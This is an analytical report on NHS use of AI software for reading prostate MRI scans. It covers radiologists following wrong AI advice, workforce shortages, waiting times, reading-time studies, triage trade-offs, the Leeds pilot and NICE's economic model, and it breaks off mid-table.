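The non-experts also read scans from established prostate centres, mostly taken on one manufacturer's scanners, and the researchers had excluded images with severe distortions. If a small hospital's images are poorer, the AI could make more mistakes there, where radiologists are least able to spot them. It is therefore plausible that AI helps less experienced radiologists, but the evidence does not show that it helps at the hospitals where they work.

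### When radiologists follow wrong advice

Incorrect AI output may lead a radiologist to change a correct score. Ponsiglione and colleagues describe a resident who scored a suspicious area 3, then lowered the score to 2 after seeing the AI output. The patient had grade group 3 cancer, and in practice the lower score could have meant he missed out on a biopsy.

The two residents changed 19 scores between them, while the two experts changed seven. Less experienced readers therefore seem more easily influenced by the AI, which could explain why they sometimes improve more with it and why they may be more likely to make errors when it is wrong.

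It is harder to tell how often readers in the international study followed bad advice. Their scores differed between the two readings in 33% of cases, and crossed the cut-off of 3 in 17%. Some of these differences must be ordinary inconsistency between readings weeks apart. The changes improved accuracy on average, and readers seem to have trusted this AI too little rather than too much. Non-experts often kept their own false alarms, which Twilt and colleagues attribute to a reluctance to miss a cancer.

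Even if AI improves radiologists' average accuracy, it can still make them less accurate on the scans it gets wrong. A better test would be to show radiologists some deliberately incorrect AI results, count how often they follow them, and compare their scores with those they give the same scans without AI.

The usual answer to this worry is for radiologists to commit to a score before seeing the AI output. The readers in the Siemens study did this and changed only 6% of their scores, compared with 33% in the international study, although the washout accounts for some of the difference. Doing so probably makes radiologists more attached to their own judgement, which would limit both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. Committing first did not prevent the five wrong score reductions in men with significant cancer.

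A hospital could go further and let the AI raise a score but never lower one. In the Siemens study, this rule would have prevented those five mistakes and kept the one cancer that the AI helped to find. But it would also have kept the seven new false alarms and prevented the ten correct reductions. Overall, the AI would have helped readers flag one more cancer but led to seven more false alarms, which is a poor trade-off.

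The rule would also prevent the main benefit in the Pi study, avoided biopsies, because doctors can only avoid them by letting the software lower their suspicion. A hospital therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants the AI to catch missed cancers or to prevent unnecessary biopsies. If it wants both, it has to accept that the AI will sometimes lead a radiologist to abandon a correct reading.

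### Loss of skill

Radiologists might also become less skilled if they get used to the software pointing out suspicious areas. Reader studies are too short to detect this. The international study lasted four months, and each reader saw only 60 scans, each of them twice.

The concern is reasonable because practice seems to matter in prostate MRI. The trainees in *Prostate MRI learning curves* improved fastest over their first 50 cases. A trainee who sees the AI's marks from the start may spend those cases learning to check suggestions rather than search a scan. But immediate feedback from a good tool could help trainees learn faster, especially if they search the scan themselves first.

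Using AI as a second reader would preserve that practice and make it easy for hospitals to monitor radiologists' skill. If the system saves each radiologist's first score, the hospital can compare those scores with later biopsy results to see whether unassisted accuracy falls over time. It would need to account for changes in its patients and also check some clear scans, since biopsies mostly follow suspicious ones. If radiologists see the AI output from the start, the hospital would have to set aside some scans for them to read without it.

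Radiologists will still need to read some scans unaided even if the tools work well, because software can fail and some patients will always be unsuitable for it.

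## Rising scan demand and the shortage of radiologists

NICE also argues for the tools on the grounds that demand for prostate MRI has outgrown the supply of radiologists. Imaging as a whole is growing faster than the radiology workforce, but the national figures do not count prostate scans separately or show that slow reading of scans is the main reason men wait for a diagnosis.

### How MRI became the first test

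Until the late 2010s, a man with a raised PSA level usually went straight to a biopsy, in which the operator sampled the prostate without knowing where a tumour might be. The first PROMIS results, published in 2017, showed that this method missed many cancers.

The PRECISION trial, published in 2018, tested using MRI to decide who needed a biopsy. Researchers randomly assigned 500 men to have either a standard biopsy or an MRI scan, followed by a targeted biopsy only if the scan looked suspicious. They found significant cancer in 38% of the MRI group and 26% of the standard biopsy group. Fewer men in the MRI group were diagnosed with low-grade cancer (9% against 22%), and 28% of that group avoided a biopsy.

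The NHS moved quickly towards MRI before biopsy. According to *Early economic evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging for prostate cancer detection*, a 2018 report argued for the approach using services already running in London and Manchester, and NICE changed its guideline in 2019. European guidelines endorsed it that year too, according to *A 10‐year analysis of MRI‐driven prostate cancer diagnosis and active surveillance* (Sushentsev, Comune and colleagues, 2025).

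If the PRECISION trial is a guide, scanning men before biopsy replaced every 100 biopsies with 100 scans and about 72 biopsies. That reduced the work for urologists and pathologists but added a lot for radiologists. The increase was mostly one-off, because once nearly every eligible man has a scan before biopsy, further growth has to come from more referrals or more follow-up scans.

### What the growth figures measure

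Evidence of rising demand usually covers "complex" imaging, meaning CT, MRI and nuclear medicine scans. Radiologists report almost all of these. The figures below come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, the latest annual survey by the specialty's professional body.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All imaging, England | 2023/24 to 2024/25 | 5.9% |
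| Complex imaging, England | 2023/24 to 2024/25 | 9% |
| Complex scans needing a radiologist's report | 2020 to 2025 | 5.9% a year |
| Consultant radiologists, UK | 2024 to 2025 | 4.3% |
| Consultant radiologists, UK | 2020 to 2025 | 3.9% a year |

Over five years, these rates imply about 33% more complex scans and 21% more consultants, or roughly 10% more scans per consultant. The average for scans depends heavily on its starting point, because the pandemic disrupted imaging in 2020. But the previous year's census, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*, found a similar gap, with demand for CT and MRI up 8% and the workforce up 4.7%.

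Some of the growth came from A&E departments rather than cancer clinics. A&E accounted for 21% of complex imaging in England in 2024/25, and its use rose by 12% that year. Those figures imply that complex imaging outside A&E rose by about 8%, so emergency scans are not the main explanation. The 8% covers scans for all diseases, so prostate MRI could have grown faster or slower.

Diagnoses are another possible guide, but the published counts differ. NICE took its figure of 56,000 a year from a general facts page by Prostate Cancer UK and did not tie it to a particular year. National Health Executive reported 58,000 for 2023. The two figures are compatible, and the difference between them is not evidence of growth.

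*Fortifying our frontline*, Prostate Cancer UK's own workforce report (Ellis and Mac Eyeson, 2026), gives a third figure of 55,000 for England, also in 2023. This may be an earlier count, since cancer registries revise their totals as late records arrive.

Ellis and Mac Eyeson also cite a projection that the UK incidence rate will rise by 15% between 2023–2025 and 2038–2040, with around 85,100 cases a year by the end of that period. The rate would rise by slightly less than 1% a year, but the number of cases will rise faster because the population is growing and ageing. On its own, rising incidence would probably increase demand for scans much more slowly than imaging has grown recently.

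Follow-up scans also add to the workload. Ellis and Mac Eyeson estimate that 20,000 to 25,000 men diagnosed in England each year may be suitable for active surveillance, which usually involves repeat MRI. NICE's draft does not cover these scans, so tools used within its terms could not help with them.

### The shortage of radiologists

The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK is short of the equivalent of 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists, or 32% of the number it needs. The estimate for 2024 was 29%, and the College expects 40% by 2030 if current trends continue. In England, the shortfall is 33% and the forecast is 41%.

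The shortfall varies by region and type of hospital. It is 22% in London and 43% in the North East, and averages 19% in specialist hospitals, 30% in teaching hospitals and 43% in small acute hospitals. Over the past five years, the consultant workforce grew by 4.1% a year in larger hospitals but shrank by 1.4% a year in small and medium ones. NICE's committee saw particular potential for AI in places without specialist expertise, many of which are probably also losing radiologists.

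Hospitals cover the gap by paying staff overtime, hiring temporary doctors and sending scans to outside companies. Clinical directors, who run the radiology departments, estimated that their staff read 66% of MRI scans within contracted hours. Outside companies read about 24%, and staff on overtime read about 11%. Across all types of scan, these measures cost £362 million in 2025, twice as much as in 2021. Outsourcing accounted for £241 million of that.

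The College points out that £362 million would pay the salaries of more than 3,000 consultants. The NHS could not quickly switch to hiring them, because specialty training takes nearly six years on average and 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025. About three in ten NHS consultant radiologists also work part-time for the outside companies, so moving a scan from a hospital to a company may only change who pays the radiologist.

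Specialists in prostate imaging are much scarcer. Ellis and Mac Eyeson report that the UK has only 351 consultant uroradiologists, or 0.5 per 100,000 people. If they were spread evenly, most NHS trusts would have two or three, and one resignation or long illness could leave a small department without cover. The figure is a better guide to how many hospitals can offer an expert second opinion than to the total number of readers, because general radiologists also read prostate scans.

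The 32% in their report comes from the College, so the report should not count as independent confirmation of the overall shortage. It says patients in some areas wait weeks for someone to read their scans, but does not say how many patients or which areas.

### How the College calculates the shortfall

The census contains enough figures to check the percentage. The NHS has the equivalent of 4,396 full-time permanent consultants and 466 locums, or 4,862 in total. Adding the missing 2,313 gives 7,175, the number the College thinks the UK needs:

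shortfall = 2,313 / 7,175 = 32%

The shortfall is therefore a share of the workforce the College wants, and closing it would mean increasing the present workforce by 48%.

The 4,862 is a count of staff, but the 7,175 is the College's estimate of how many consultants are needed to meet demand within their contracted hours. At least one of the College's methods starts from the volume of imaging. Under that definition of need, a scan read on overtime or by an outside company adds to the shortfall even if the report arrives on time, so the 32% does not mean that a third of scans go unread. The definition probably explains why the 32% is so close to the third of MRI scans that hospital staff do not read within contracted hours.

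A definition of the shortfall based on scan volume also counts scans that patients did not need. The College itself complains that doctors request too many scans that do not contribute to care. Cutting those requests would reduce the shortfall without hiring anyone.

The College represents radiologists and campaigns for more training posts, so it has an interest in a large estimate. Every department answered the census, so the results don't come only from the most stretched ones. But the estimate also depends on a judgement about how many radiologists the NHS should have. Someone who accepted permanent outsourcing would calculate a much smaller shortage from the same data.

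The forecast is less certain than the current estimate. If demand kept growing by 5.9% a year and the workforce by 3.9%, the formula above would give a shortfall of 38% in 2030, so the College's 40% is close to what recent trends would produce. An earlier forecast proved too high. According to Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe*, the College expected a 44% shortfall by 2025, or 3,613 consultants, unless the NHS improved training, investment and retention. Recruitment may have gone better than the College feared, but the College has also changed its method, so the two figures are hard to compare.

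The number of scans has grown faster than the number of staff, spending on stopgap measures has doubled in four years, and only 19% of clinical directors say they have enough consultants for safe and effective care. Faster reading would address only part of the shortage, because consultants spend 48% of their time reporting scans and another 16% on team meetings, including preparation.

### Performance against the 28-day standard

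NHS trusts have had to meet the 28-day standard for 75% of patients since October 2021, and the target was due to rise to 80% by March 2026.

NICE cites a much lower figure for urological cancers, which include bladder and kidney cancer as well as prostate cancer. Between October 2021 and June 2024, 29% of urological referrals that ended in a cancer diagnosis met the standard.

The 75% target also covers people who turn out not to have cancer, so the 29% is not directly comparable with it. A man with a clear scan can often get his result soon after the MRI, while a man with cancer also has to wait for a biopsy and pathology. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) estimates that about 8 in 10 men with a raised PSA result do not have prostate cancer. Suppose, in line with that estimate, that 20 of 100 men referred to a hospital have cancer. If six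 of them and 70 of the other 80 get their results within 28 days, the hospital scores 76% and meets the original target, even though 14 of the 20 men with cancer waited longer than 28 days.

Delays appear to persist in more recent figures. Ellis and Mac Eyeson report that 38% of patients who started prostate cancer treatment between January and August 2025 had waited more than 62 days since their referral. That period includes the wait between diagnosis and treatment, which a tool for reading the first scan would not shorten. For all suspected cancers, the UK government's *Major expansion of research and treatment for prostate cancer* (2026) says about 95,000 more patients got a diagnosis or all-clear on time than in the previous year. That increase could partly reflect more referrals, so it does not show how much the percentage improved.

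### Where the time goes

The 28-day standard measures only the total wait, which could be long for several reasons. The table gives invented figures for two hospitals where a man with cancer waits 42 days.

| Stage | Hospital A | Hospital B | What a reading tool could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referral to scan | 12 days | 8 days | Nothing directly |
| Scan to report | 6 days | 18 days | Reading time and the order of the queue |
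| Report to biopsy | 12 days | 6 days | Earlier booking, or fewer biopsies competing for slots |
| Biopsy to pathology result | 7 days | 6 days | Fewer samples, if fewer men have biopsies |
| Result to appointment | 5 days | 4 days | Nothing directly |
| Total | 42 days | 42 days | |

If an AI tool cut the wait for a report to one day, the man at hospital B would be diagnosed in 25 days, which meets the standard. The man at hospital A would still wait 37 days. Even with instant reports, hospital A would miss the standard unless it also found earlier scanner or biopsy slots.

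National data suggest that long waits for a scan are more common than long waits for a report. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, 22% of patients in 2025 waited more than six weeks for a scan, against a target of 1%. In 2024/25, hospitals took more than 28 days to report over a million imaging studies, nearly half a million of them complex. England carries out well over 40 million imaging tests a year and about 28% of scans are complex, so fewer than 5% of complex scans were reported that late.

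Long waits for a scan therefore seem to be more common than very late reports. The comparison is rough, since the figure for scans probably counts people still on the waiting list, which over-represents long waits. Hospitals also usually move urgent cancer referrals up both queues. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, NHS England's rule is that no report should take more than four weeks after the scan. A prostate report that only just met that limit could still cause serious delay, because it would use up the whole 28-day standard by itself.

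East Sussex Healthcare, a hospital trust, reduced its waits by organising the pathway better. In 2020, it found that men who went on to have robotic surgery for prostate cancer had waited an average of 60 days from referral to diagnosis. It created a "navigator" role for someone to phone patients, book their MRI scans and stay in contact until they had a diagnosis. Ellis and Mac Eyeson report that the average wait then fell to 32 days. The before-and-after comparison covered only men who had robotic surgery at one trust, and the pandemic may have inflated the starting figure. But the 28-day reduction is far more than a reading tool could achieve at a hospital that already reports its scans within a week.

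In a trial at some North London hospitals, specially trained nurses assess referrals, request scans, look at the MRI for signs of cancer and take biopsies. Nearly 80% of patients have had a diagnosis within 28 days. The nurses took on several stages at once, so it is unclear from the result which change helped most.

Biopsies need trained staff as well as equipment. Regional cancer alliances were instructed to ensure that, by early 2026, every provider had at least one non-doctor trained to take biopsies. If a hospital lacks biopsy slots, faster MRI reports will mostly move men from waiting for a report to waiting for a biopsy. A tool that safely reduced the number of biopsies would be the exception, because it would free slots for the men who still needed one.

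A hospital considering an AI tool to cut waits should first record when its own patients reach each stage of care. The time between scan and report is the most that faster reading can save directly. NICE describes report times as variable and sometimes lengthy, so some hospitals probably have a lot to gain and others very little.

### Shorter scans could mean more reports

The PRIME trial, published in 2025, tested whether the shorter bpMRI scan, which leaves out the contrast images, finds as many significant cancers as the full mpMRI scan. Each man had the full scan. Radiologists first reported it without seeing the contrast images, then looked at those images and reported again. Both methods led to a diagnosis of significant cancer in about 29% of men, so using the shorter scan could make MRI appointments easier to get.

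Ellis and Mac Eyeson say the shorter scan reduces scanning time by a third. If appointments shortened by the same proportion, a scanner that handles 12 men a day could handle 18. Radiologists would then have up to 50% more scans to report from that machine. Each bpMRI scan has fewer images, which may save a little reading time, and nobody needs to supervise a contrast injection, but these savings are unlikely to offset the increase.

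The trial's result applies to high-quality scans, and Ellis and Mac Eyeson want to see results from another trial, PACIFIC, before deciding whether the shorter scan works well enough in the UK. The same concern about reporting applies to community diagnostic centres, which could offer more MRI appointments outside hospitals. One clinical director told the Royal College of Radiologists that their department had doubled its scanning capacity while losing three radiologists.

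### Screening

A national screening programme could increase demand far more, but the one England has approved is very narrow. In March 2026, the UK National Screening Committee recommended a PSA test every two years for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. The draft recommendation had included men with BRCA1 variants, but the committee concluded that their risk was too low for the benefits of screening to outweigh the harms (UK National Screening Committee, *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting*, 2026).

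The committee recommended against screening all men, or any other high-risk group. It thought population screening would probably do more harm than good, because many men would have unnecessary biopsies or treatment, and some would end up with incontinence or erectile dysfunction. It reached the same view about men with a family history but no BRCA2 variant. It was uncertain whether screening would do more good than harm for Black men, who have about twice the usual risk of prostate cancer.

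The UK government accepted the recommendation for England on 2 June and expects the programme to begin in 2027. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were still considering it then. The programme should add little to the national MRI workload because few men qualify and only those with a raised PSA result would normally need a scan.

A minister told the House of Lords in June that AI will not be part of the screening programme when it starts (Hansard's *Prostate Cancer Screening*, 2026). NICE's draft also excludes screening. A hospital could therefore use an AI tool to help read the scans of men referred with symptoms, but not those of men sent for an MRI after a screening test.

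The decision could still change. The government is paying researchers in Sheffield to maintain the model behind the recommendation for another three years, so that the committee can consider new evidence, including better blood tests and a more precise definition of family history. The UK National Screening Committee's *The UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026) also mentions TRANSFORM, a large trial of different ways to screen for prostate cancer. The government has offered up to £18 million to invite all eligible Black men aged 45 to 74 to the trial's second stage if the first stage goes well.

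In late October, the charity Prostate Cancer Research called on ministers to explain what they would do next on screening (*Prostate cancer debate puts pressure on Government to set out next steps*, 2026). It has estimated that wider targeted screening would cost only about £25 million more a year (*A Letter on the Urgent Need for Targeted Prostate Cancer Screening*). Even if that is right, extra funding would not immediately provide the people to read the scans. For example, if a programme tested a million men a year and one in ten had a raised result, radiologists could have up to 100,000 extra prostate scans to report each year.

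## Whether AI saves reading time or shortens waits

The argument that AI can help the NHS cope with demand is that radiologists' time is the bottleneck, that the software shortens each reading or moves urgent scans forward, and that radiologists use the time they save to read more scans, so patients get a diagnosis sooner.

Imaging as a whole is short of radiologists, but the shortage delays prostate diagnoses only where the wait for a report is a large part of men's total wait. Elsewhere, faster reading could ease radiologists' workload without helping patients much.

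Amy Rylance of Prostate Cancer UK told Healthcare Today that AI could help by "unlocking capacity to read MRI scans" and that men without cancer would get the all-clear sooner. The tools can unlock capacity only if they reduce the time it takes to read a scan.

### Measured reading times

Several studies have found that radiologists read prostate MRI faster with software. Gaur and colleagues (2018), in *Can computer-aided diagnosis assist in the identification of prostate cancer*, tested detection software they had built. *Abbreviated MR Protocols in Prostate MRI*, a 2022 review, describes similar results from two other groups that also built their own software.

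*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* (Sun et al., 2023) found a much larger saving. Sixteen radiologists from four hospitals each read 30 scans with and without AI, four weeks apart. The table gives average times for the 2018 study and median times for the 2023 study.

| Readers | Without software | With software | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018: all readers | 4.6 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 0.9 minutes (20%) |
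| 2018: moderately experienced | 6.3 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 1.9 minutes (30%) |
| 2018: highly experienced | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 0.8 minutes (23%) |
| 2023: 16 radiologists | 7.1 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes (56%) |

In the 2018 study, the software saved moderately experienced readers more than twice as much time as it saved highly experienced readers, although the moderately experienced group was slower with it than the highly experienced group was without it. Hospitals with few specialists may therefore save the most time per scan.

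These readings probably took much less time than reporting a scan in a hospital, where a radiologist also has to check the patient's history, look at any earlier scans and write a report that a urologist can act on. A four-minute saving would be more than half of a seven-minute reading but only a fifth of a 20-minute one. Part of the 2023 saving could also come from the study's own tasks, for example if readers without AI had to mark every lesion by hand.

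*Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a 2026 review, cites two further studies. In one, AI cut reading time by 21% and raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88. In the other, a model whose output came with an explanation saved non-experts 58 seconds per scan.

The 21% result is easy to credit to the wrong product. *Practical applications of AI in body imaging*, a 2025 review, names AI-Rad Companion, QP-Prostate and Quantib Prostate, then says studies show that "the software" shortens readings. Its AUC figures and the 63% improvement it gives for agreement between readers match the results of Winkel and colleagues' study of Siemens's syngo.via platform, in which agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.36. These figures are therefore poor evidence that QP-Prostate or Quantib Prostate saves time, and only indirect evidence about AI-Rad Companion.

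None of these studies seems to have timed radiologists using any of the five tools that NICE backed. A hospital should ask each maker for reading times with its current product, and check whether those times cover the whole report or only looking at the images.

The York reviewers planned to collect data for NICE on reading times and turnaround times for reports, and to examine whether a radiologist's experience affected them. NICE's protocol also listed the time until patients had cancer ruled out, received a diagnosis or started treatment. The makers still have to show how the tools affect workload and waits, pharmaphorum reported.

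### Why a reading can take longer with AI

Experience in hospitals has been less encouraging than the timed studies. Ellis and Mac Eyeson cite the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, in which 75% of radiology departments were using AI tools of some kind but the benefits for workload were limited and uneven. One reason was that AI slowed reporting by giving radiologists more information to review. Departments also had to spend time monitoring the tools after installing them.

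The census covers AI for all kinds of imaging, so a good prostate tool could do better than average. But the same problems could easily arise with prostate MRI. If the software marks three areas and two are harmless, the radiologist has to examine and dismiss those two. The radiologist may also need to correct the software's outline of the prostate before relying on the volume calculated from it.

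Ellis and Mac Eyeson also describe how a research team funded through the National Institute for Health and Care Research reviewed 140 studies of AI in radiology. The team found promising evidence that AI could improve workflow when a human also reads the scan, but the evidence was limited overall and mixed for some outcomes. This assessment, from Prostate Cancer UK's own workforce report, is more cautious than Rylance's statement.

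In the NHS breast screening programme, two people normally read each mammogram, so AI could in principle replace one of them. A prostate scan normally has one reader, so using AI as a "second pair of eyes" adds a reading. Even for breast screening, the Royal College of Radiologists has warned that AI will not fix the immediate need for more radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, its response to the EDITH trial.

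Speed also conflicts with safety. If radiologists search every scan as thoroughly as they would without AI, the software can save time only on tasks such as measuring the prostate, outlining lesions for the biopsy and filling in the report. To save more time, radiologists would probably have to search less carefully where the software has marked nothing. That would weaken the human check that NICE relies on to catch the software's mistakes.

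Shorter reading times are good evidence of efficiency only if accuracy does not fall. *Enhancing Radiologist Productivity with Artificial Intelligence in Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)*, a 2025 review, states this condition explicitly. Sun and colleagues' results meet it on average, since specificity rose and sensitivity did not fall. The review also found that studies of AI for spinal MRI did not always specify how much time the software saved, if any. Claims that prostate tools improve "workflow" should also be checked for a measured time saving.

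### A queue of 100 scans a week

A hypothetical hospital receives 100 prostate scans a week and has 30 hours of radiologist time to read them. At 20 minutes per scan, its radiologists can read 90.

| Way of working | Minutes per scan | Scans read each week | Change in backlog each week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 20 | 90 | +10 |
| AI shortens each reading | 18 | 100 | No change |
| Checking the AI output lengthens each reading | 21 | About 86 | About +14 |
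| AI only changes the order | 20 | 90 | +10 |

The hospital is already close to keeping up, so small differences in reading time have large effects on the backlog. Saving two minutes stops the backlog from growing, while adding one minute makes it grow about 40% faster.

Reading each scan in 18 minutes would let the hospital keep up with new scans, but it wouldn't clear the existing backlog. If the hospital had worked without AI for ten weeks, 100 scans would be waiting. To clear them over the next ten weeks while keeping up with new arrivals, the radiologists would have to read 110 scans a week, or one every 16.4 minutes. Or they could keep reading at 18 minutes per scan, and the hospital could pay for a one-off 30 hours of overtime to clear the backlog.

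Whether AI shrinks this backlog depends on how much time it saves per scan. If it cut 0.9 minutes from each 20-minute reading, the average saving in the 2018 study, the radiologists could read 94 scans a week and the backlog would still grow. If it saved four minutes, as in the 2023 study, they could read 112 and the backlog would shrink by 12 a week. A hospital would need to time its own radiologists to know which result to expect.

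Any estimate of the time AI saves should include the time it requires outside the reading itself. Suppose AI cut each reading from 20 minutes to 18, but radiologists spent two of their 30 reading hours each week reviewing the software's errors and dealing with failed analyses. They would read 93 scans a week, only three more than without AI.

### Where the saved time goes

The example assumes that radiologists spend every saved minute on more prostate scans, but they may also report CT scans for A&E, attend cancer team meetings and train junior doctors. Saving two minutes on each of 90 scans frees three hours a week, but the prostate queue shrinks only if the department schedules more prostate scans in that time. Using those hours for urgent CT scans could be just as valuable to the hospital, but it would not shorten waits for prostate patients.

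Many hospitals also keep their backlogs from growing by paying for overtime or sending scans to outside companies. If the invented hospital already sent its ten surplus scans to an outside company each week, faster reading would let it read them itself. That would save money, but it would shorten patients' waits only if the outside company had been slower.

Reporting more scans would also add to any queue for biopsies. If 60% of scans look suspicious, reporting 100 scans a week instead of 90 would send up to six more men a week for biopsy.

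Professor Prabhakar Rajan similarly told the Science Media Centre that researchers still need to find out whether the tools improve efficiency across the whole diagnostic pathway. That would require a study comparing the time from referral to result at hospitals with and without AI, rather than reading time alone.

### What triage does to waits

Triage can speed up diagnosis without saving reading time. NICE argues for first reading the scans of men most likely to need a biopsy, because these men still have the biopsy and pathology ahead of them.

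Moving flagged scans up the queue makes the other patients wait longer. Suppose 40 of the invented hospital's 100 weekly patients have significant cancer, and the hospital uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The tool flags 60 scans, 36 from men with significant cancer and 24 from men without it. The 40 unflagged scans include four from men with significant cancer.

The radiologists read all 60 flagged scans first, which leaves time for 30 of the 40 others. After ten weeks there are still 100 scans waiting, but now none of them is flagged.

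| Patient's scan | Wait for a reading in order of arrival | Wait with triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | About 8 days | Almost none |
| Not flagged | About 8 days | About 23 days |

(The waits are for a scan that arrives after ten weeks: 100 waiting scans divided by 90 readings a week, or by the 30 readings a week left for unflagged scans.)

Most men with cancer wait about a week less. However, about ten of the 100 men in the backlog have a significant cancer that the tool missed, and they wait two weeks longer. Prostate cancer usually grows slowly, so the delay may not harm many of them, but they would have no way of knowing that the software had moved them back.

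The longer waits for all-clears also conflict with Rylance's hope that men without cancer will get good news sooner. They could lower a hospital's score on the 28-day standard, which counts all-clears as well as cancer diagnoses. A hospital could limit these waits by setting a maximum for unflagged scans, but if the queue kept growing, those scans would gradually use up the time reserved for flagged ones.

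Triage is much less risky where radiologists already keep up with demand, but it also achieves less there. If a hospital reports every scan by the next day, changing the order in which scans are read can save a patient one day at most.

### The pilot led from Leeds

The NHS pilot of Prostate Intelligence (Pi) is meant to speed up the whole pathway. NHS England announced it in October 2025 as one of seven projects sharing £14 million. It has two parts, which press reports have tended to merge:

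- Leeds Teaching Hospitals planned a one-day service for about 100 men, to begin in early 2026.
- Other hospitals planned to use Pi on 10,000 scans to help radiologists report them and decide what to do next.

Up to 15 hospitals in Yorkshire, Manchester, the south-west and the east of England were due to take part in the pilot, according to Health Tech World's *NHS to pilot AI giving same-day prostate cancer results* (2025).

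At Leeds, Pi analyses the MRI within minutes. If it rates the scan high-risk, a radiologist reviews it immediately and the patient gets a biopsy appointment for that day. NHS England says doctors could give some men the all-clear the same day and confirm cancer in others a few days later. Health Tech World says diagnoses would come the next day, which seems optimistic because the NHS timetable allows five days for pathology.

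A same-day all-clear also requires a radiologist to read the low-risk scans that day. Triage can't provide this, because it moves those scans to the back of the queue. The hospital needs enough radiologist time to read every scan from the one-day clinic soon after the man leaves the scanner.

NHS England says it aims to "substantially increase" the number of patients who have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days, and that the service could save some men up to a month. Savings that large are possible only where waits are now very long. Best practice is already to complete the MRI and biopsy within seven days of referral, so a hospital that meets this timetable could save its patients less than a week.

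These are aims rather than findings. Digital Health reports that Leeds had already tested Pi for a month in August 2024, but gives no results. A short case study by Ellis and Mac Eyeson says the 15-hospital project showed that AI "effectively streamlined the triage process", but gives no waiting times or number of scans. Elsewhere, the same report describes the one-day service as a recent proposal, so the case study may refer only to the project's other uses of Pi. Neither NHS England nor the Leeds trust seems to have published reading times or waits from the project by early December 2026.

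When results from the Leeds service appear, they may not show how much of any improvement came from the AI. A one-day clinic also needs a scanner slot, an available radiologist, a biopsy slot and someone to take the biopsy. If all of those are in place, a radiologist could read the scan in 20 minutes without AI and the man could have his biopsy that afternoon. The fairest test would compare one-day clinics with and without Pi.

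Leeds would also need to track waiting times for men outside the pilot, because reserving radiologists and biopsy slots for the 100 men in it could make others wait longer.

The 10,000 scans at other hospitals could be more informative about workload if the hospitals time the readings. Saving two minutes per scan would free about 333 hours of radiologists' time. Oliver Hulson, the consultant radiologist who leads the Leeds trial, is on NICE's list of expert advisers for its assessment. He has direct experience of Pi, but he is also closely involved in a project whose team hopes to show that the tool works.

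### Clearing scans without a radiologist

The tools would save far more time if they could clear low-risk scans on their own. In the invented hospital, clearing ten scans a week without a radiologist would leave 90, the most the radiologists can read at 20 minutes each. That would stop the backlog growing, as would shortening all 100 readings by two minutes. Clearing 20 would shrink the backlog by ten scans a week.

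NICE's draft does not propose this, since a radiologist would still review every scan.

*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) gives a reason for that caution. Among men who later had their prostate removed, the software was more likely than radiologists to miss significant cancer (odds ratio 3.83). If radiologists missed 10% of such cancers, that ratio would mean the software missed about 30%. The researchers concluded that radiologists should probably always read the scans too, "thereby limiting potential time savings".

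All the men in that study had cancer confirmed by biopsy at a referral centre, so it can't show how many scans the software could safely clear in a normal clinic. A hospital could also choose a much more cautious threshold and clear only the scans with the lowest scores. Radiologists miss cancers too, since 4% of the men with the lowest score in PROMIS had significant cancer. But before removing the radiologist, a hospital would need a large study that followed up the men whose scans the software had cleared. It would also have to persuade patients. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* cites research in which most respondents preferred AI to work alongside a radiologist.

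Radiologists could move partway towards autonomous clearing without any formal decision, by reading unflagged scans more quickly. In the triage example, they could read all 100 scans within their 30 hours if they spent 15 minutes instead of 20 on each of the 40 unflagged ones. The tool misses four cancers a week in this example, so the safety of faster reading depends on how many of the four the radiologists would still find in 15 minutes.

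## Costs, gaps in the evidence and the two-year data collection

York Health Economics Consortium planned a model for NICE to estimate whether any radiologist time saved or extra cancers found would justify the tools' cost to the NHS. Neither pharmaphorum nor Healthcare Today reported a cost-effectiveness result from the draft guidance, but the plan shows how the model would work and which of its inputs are weakest.

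### The economic model

Under NICE's published protocol, the model counts costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care. It can measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, so a year in a health state rated 0.8 counts as 0.8 QALYs.

The first part of the model is a decision tree covering one year. It follows men with and without significant cancer through the scan reading and any biopsy, and gives each route a probability, a cost and an effect on health. It also includes repeat scans, radiologists' time and any improvement in quality of life from a faster diagnosis.

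The second part, called a partitioned survival model, covers the rest of the men's lives. It uses two curves: S(t), the share of men still alive after t years, and F(t), the share alive whose cancer has not progressed. The share living with progressed cancer is the gap between the curves. If u₁ and u₂ are the quality-of-life ratings without and with progression, then:

QALYs per man = sum over all years of [F(t) × u₁ + (S(t) − F(t)) × u₂] / 1.035^t

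The model discounts future health and costs by 3.5% a year, dividing a value t years from now by 1.035^t. A QALY gained 15 years from now counts as 0.6 of a QALY today. Discounting makes the tools look less cost-effective, because hospitals pay for the software now, while the benefit of finding a slow-growing cancer may not come for a decade or more.

An invented example shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose 1,000 men have an MRI scan and 400 of them have significant cancer. Suppose also that AI helps radiologists find 10 more cancers and avoid 20 unnecessary biopsies, as the international reader study by Twilt and colleagues implies. The tool costs £20 per scan and saves two minutes of a radiologist's time, which costs £100 an hour. A biopsy costs £500, and confirming and treating each additional cancer costs £8,000.

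Net cost = £20,000 − £10,000 − £3,333 + £80,000 = £86,667

If finding each additional cancer adds half a QALY after discounting, the 1,000 men gain five QALYs in total, at about £17,300 per QALY. NICE has traditionally regarded anything below £20,000 per QALY as good value. At that threshold, the benefits are worth about £13,000 more than the costs. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

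| Assumption | Range | Benefits minus costs, per 1,000 men |
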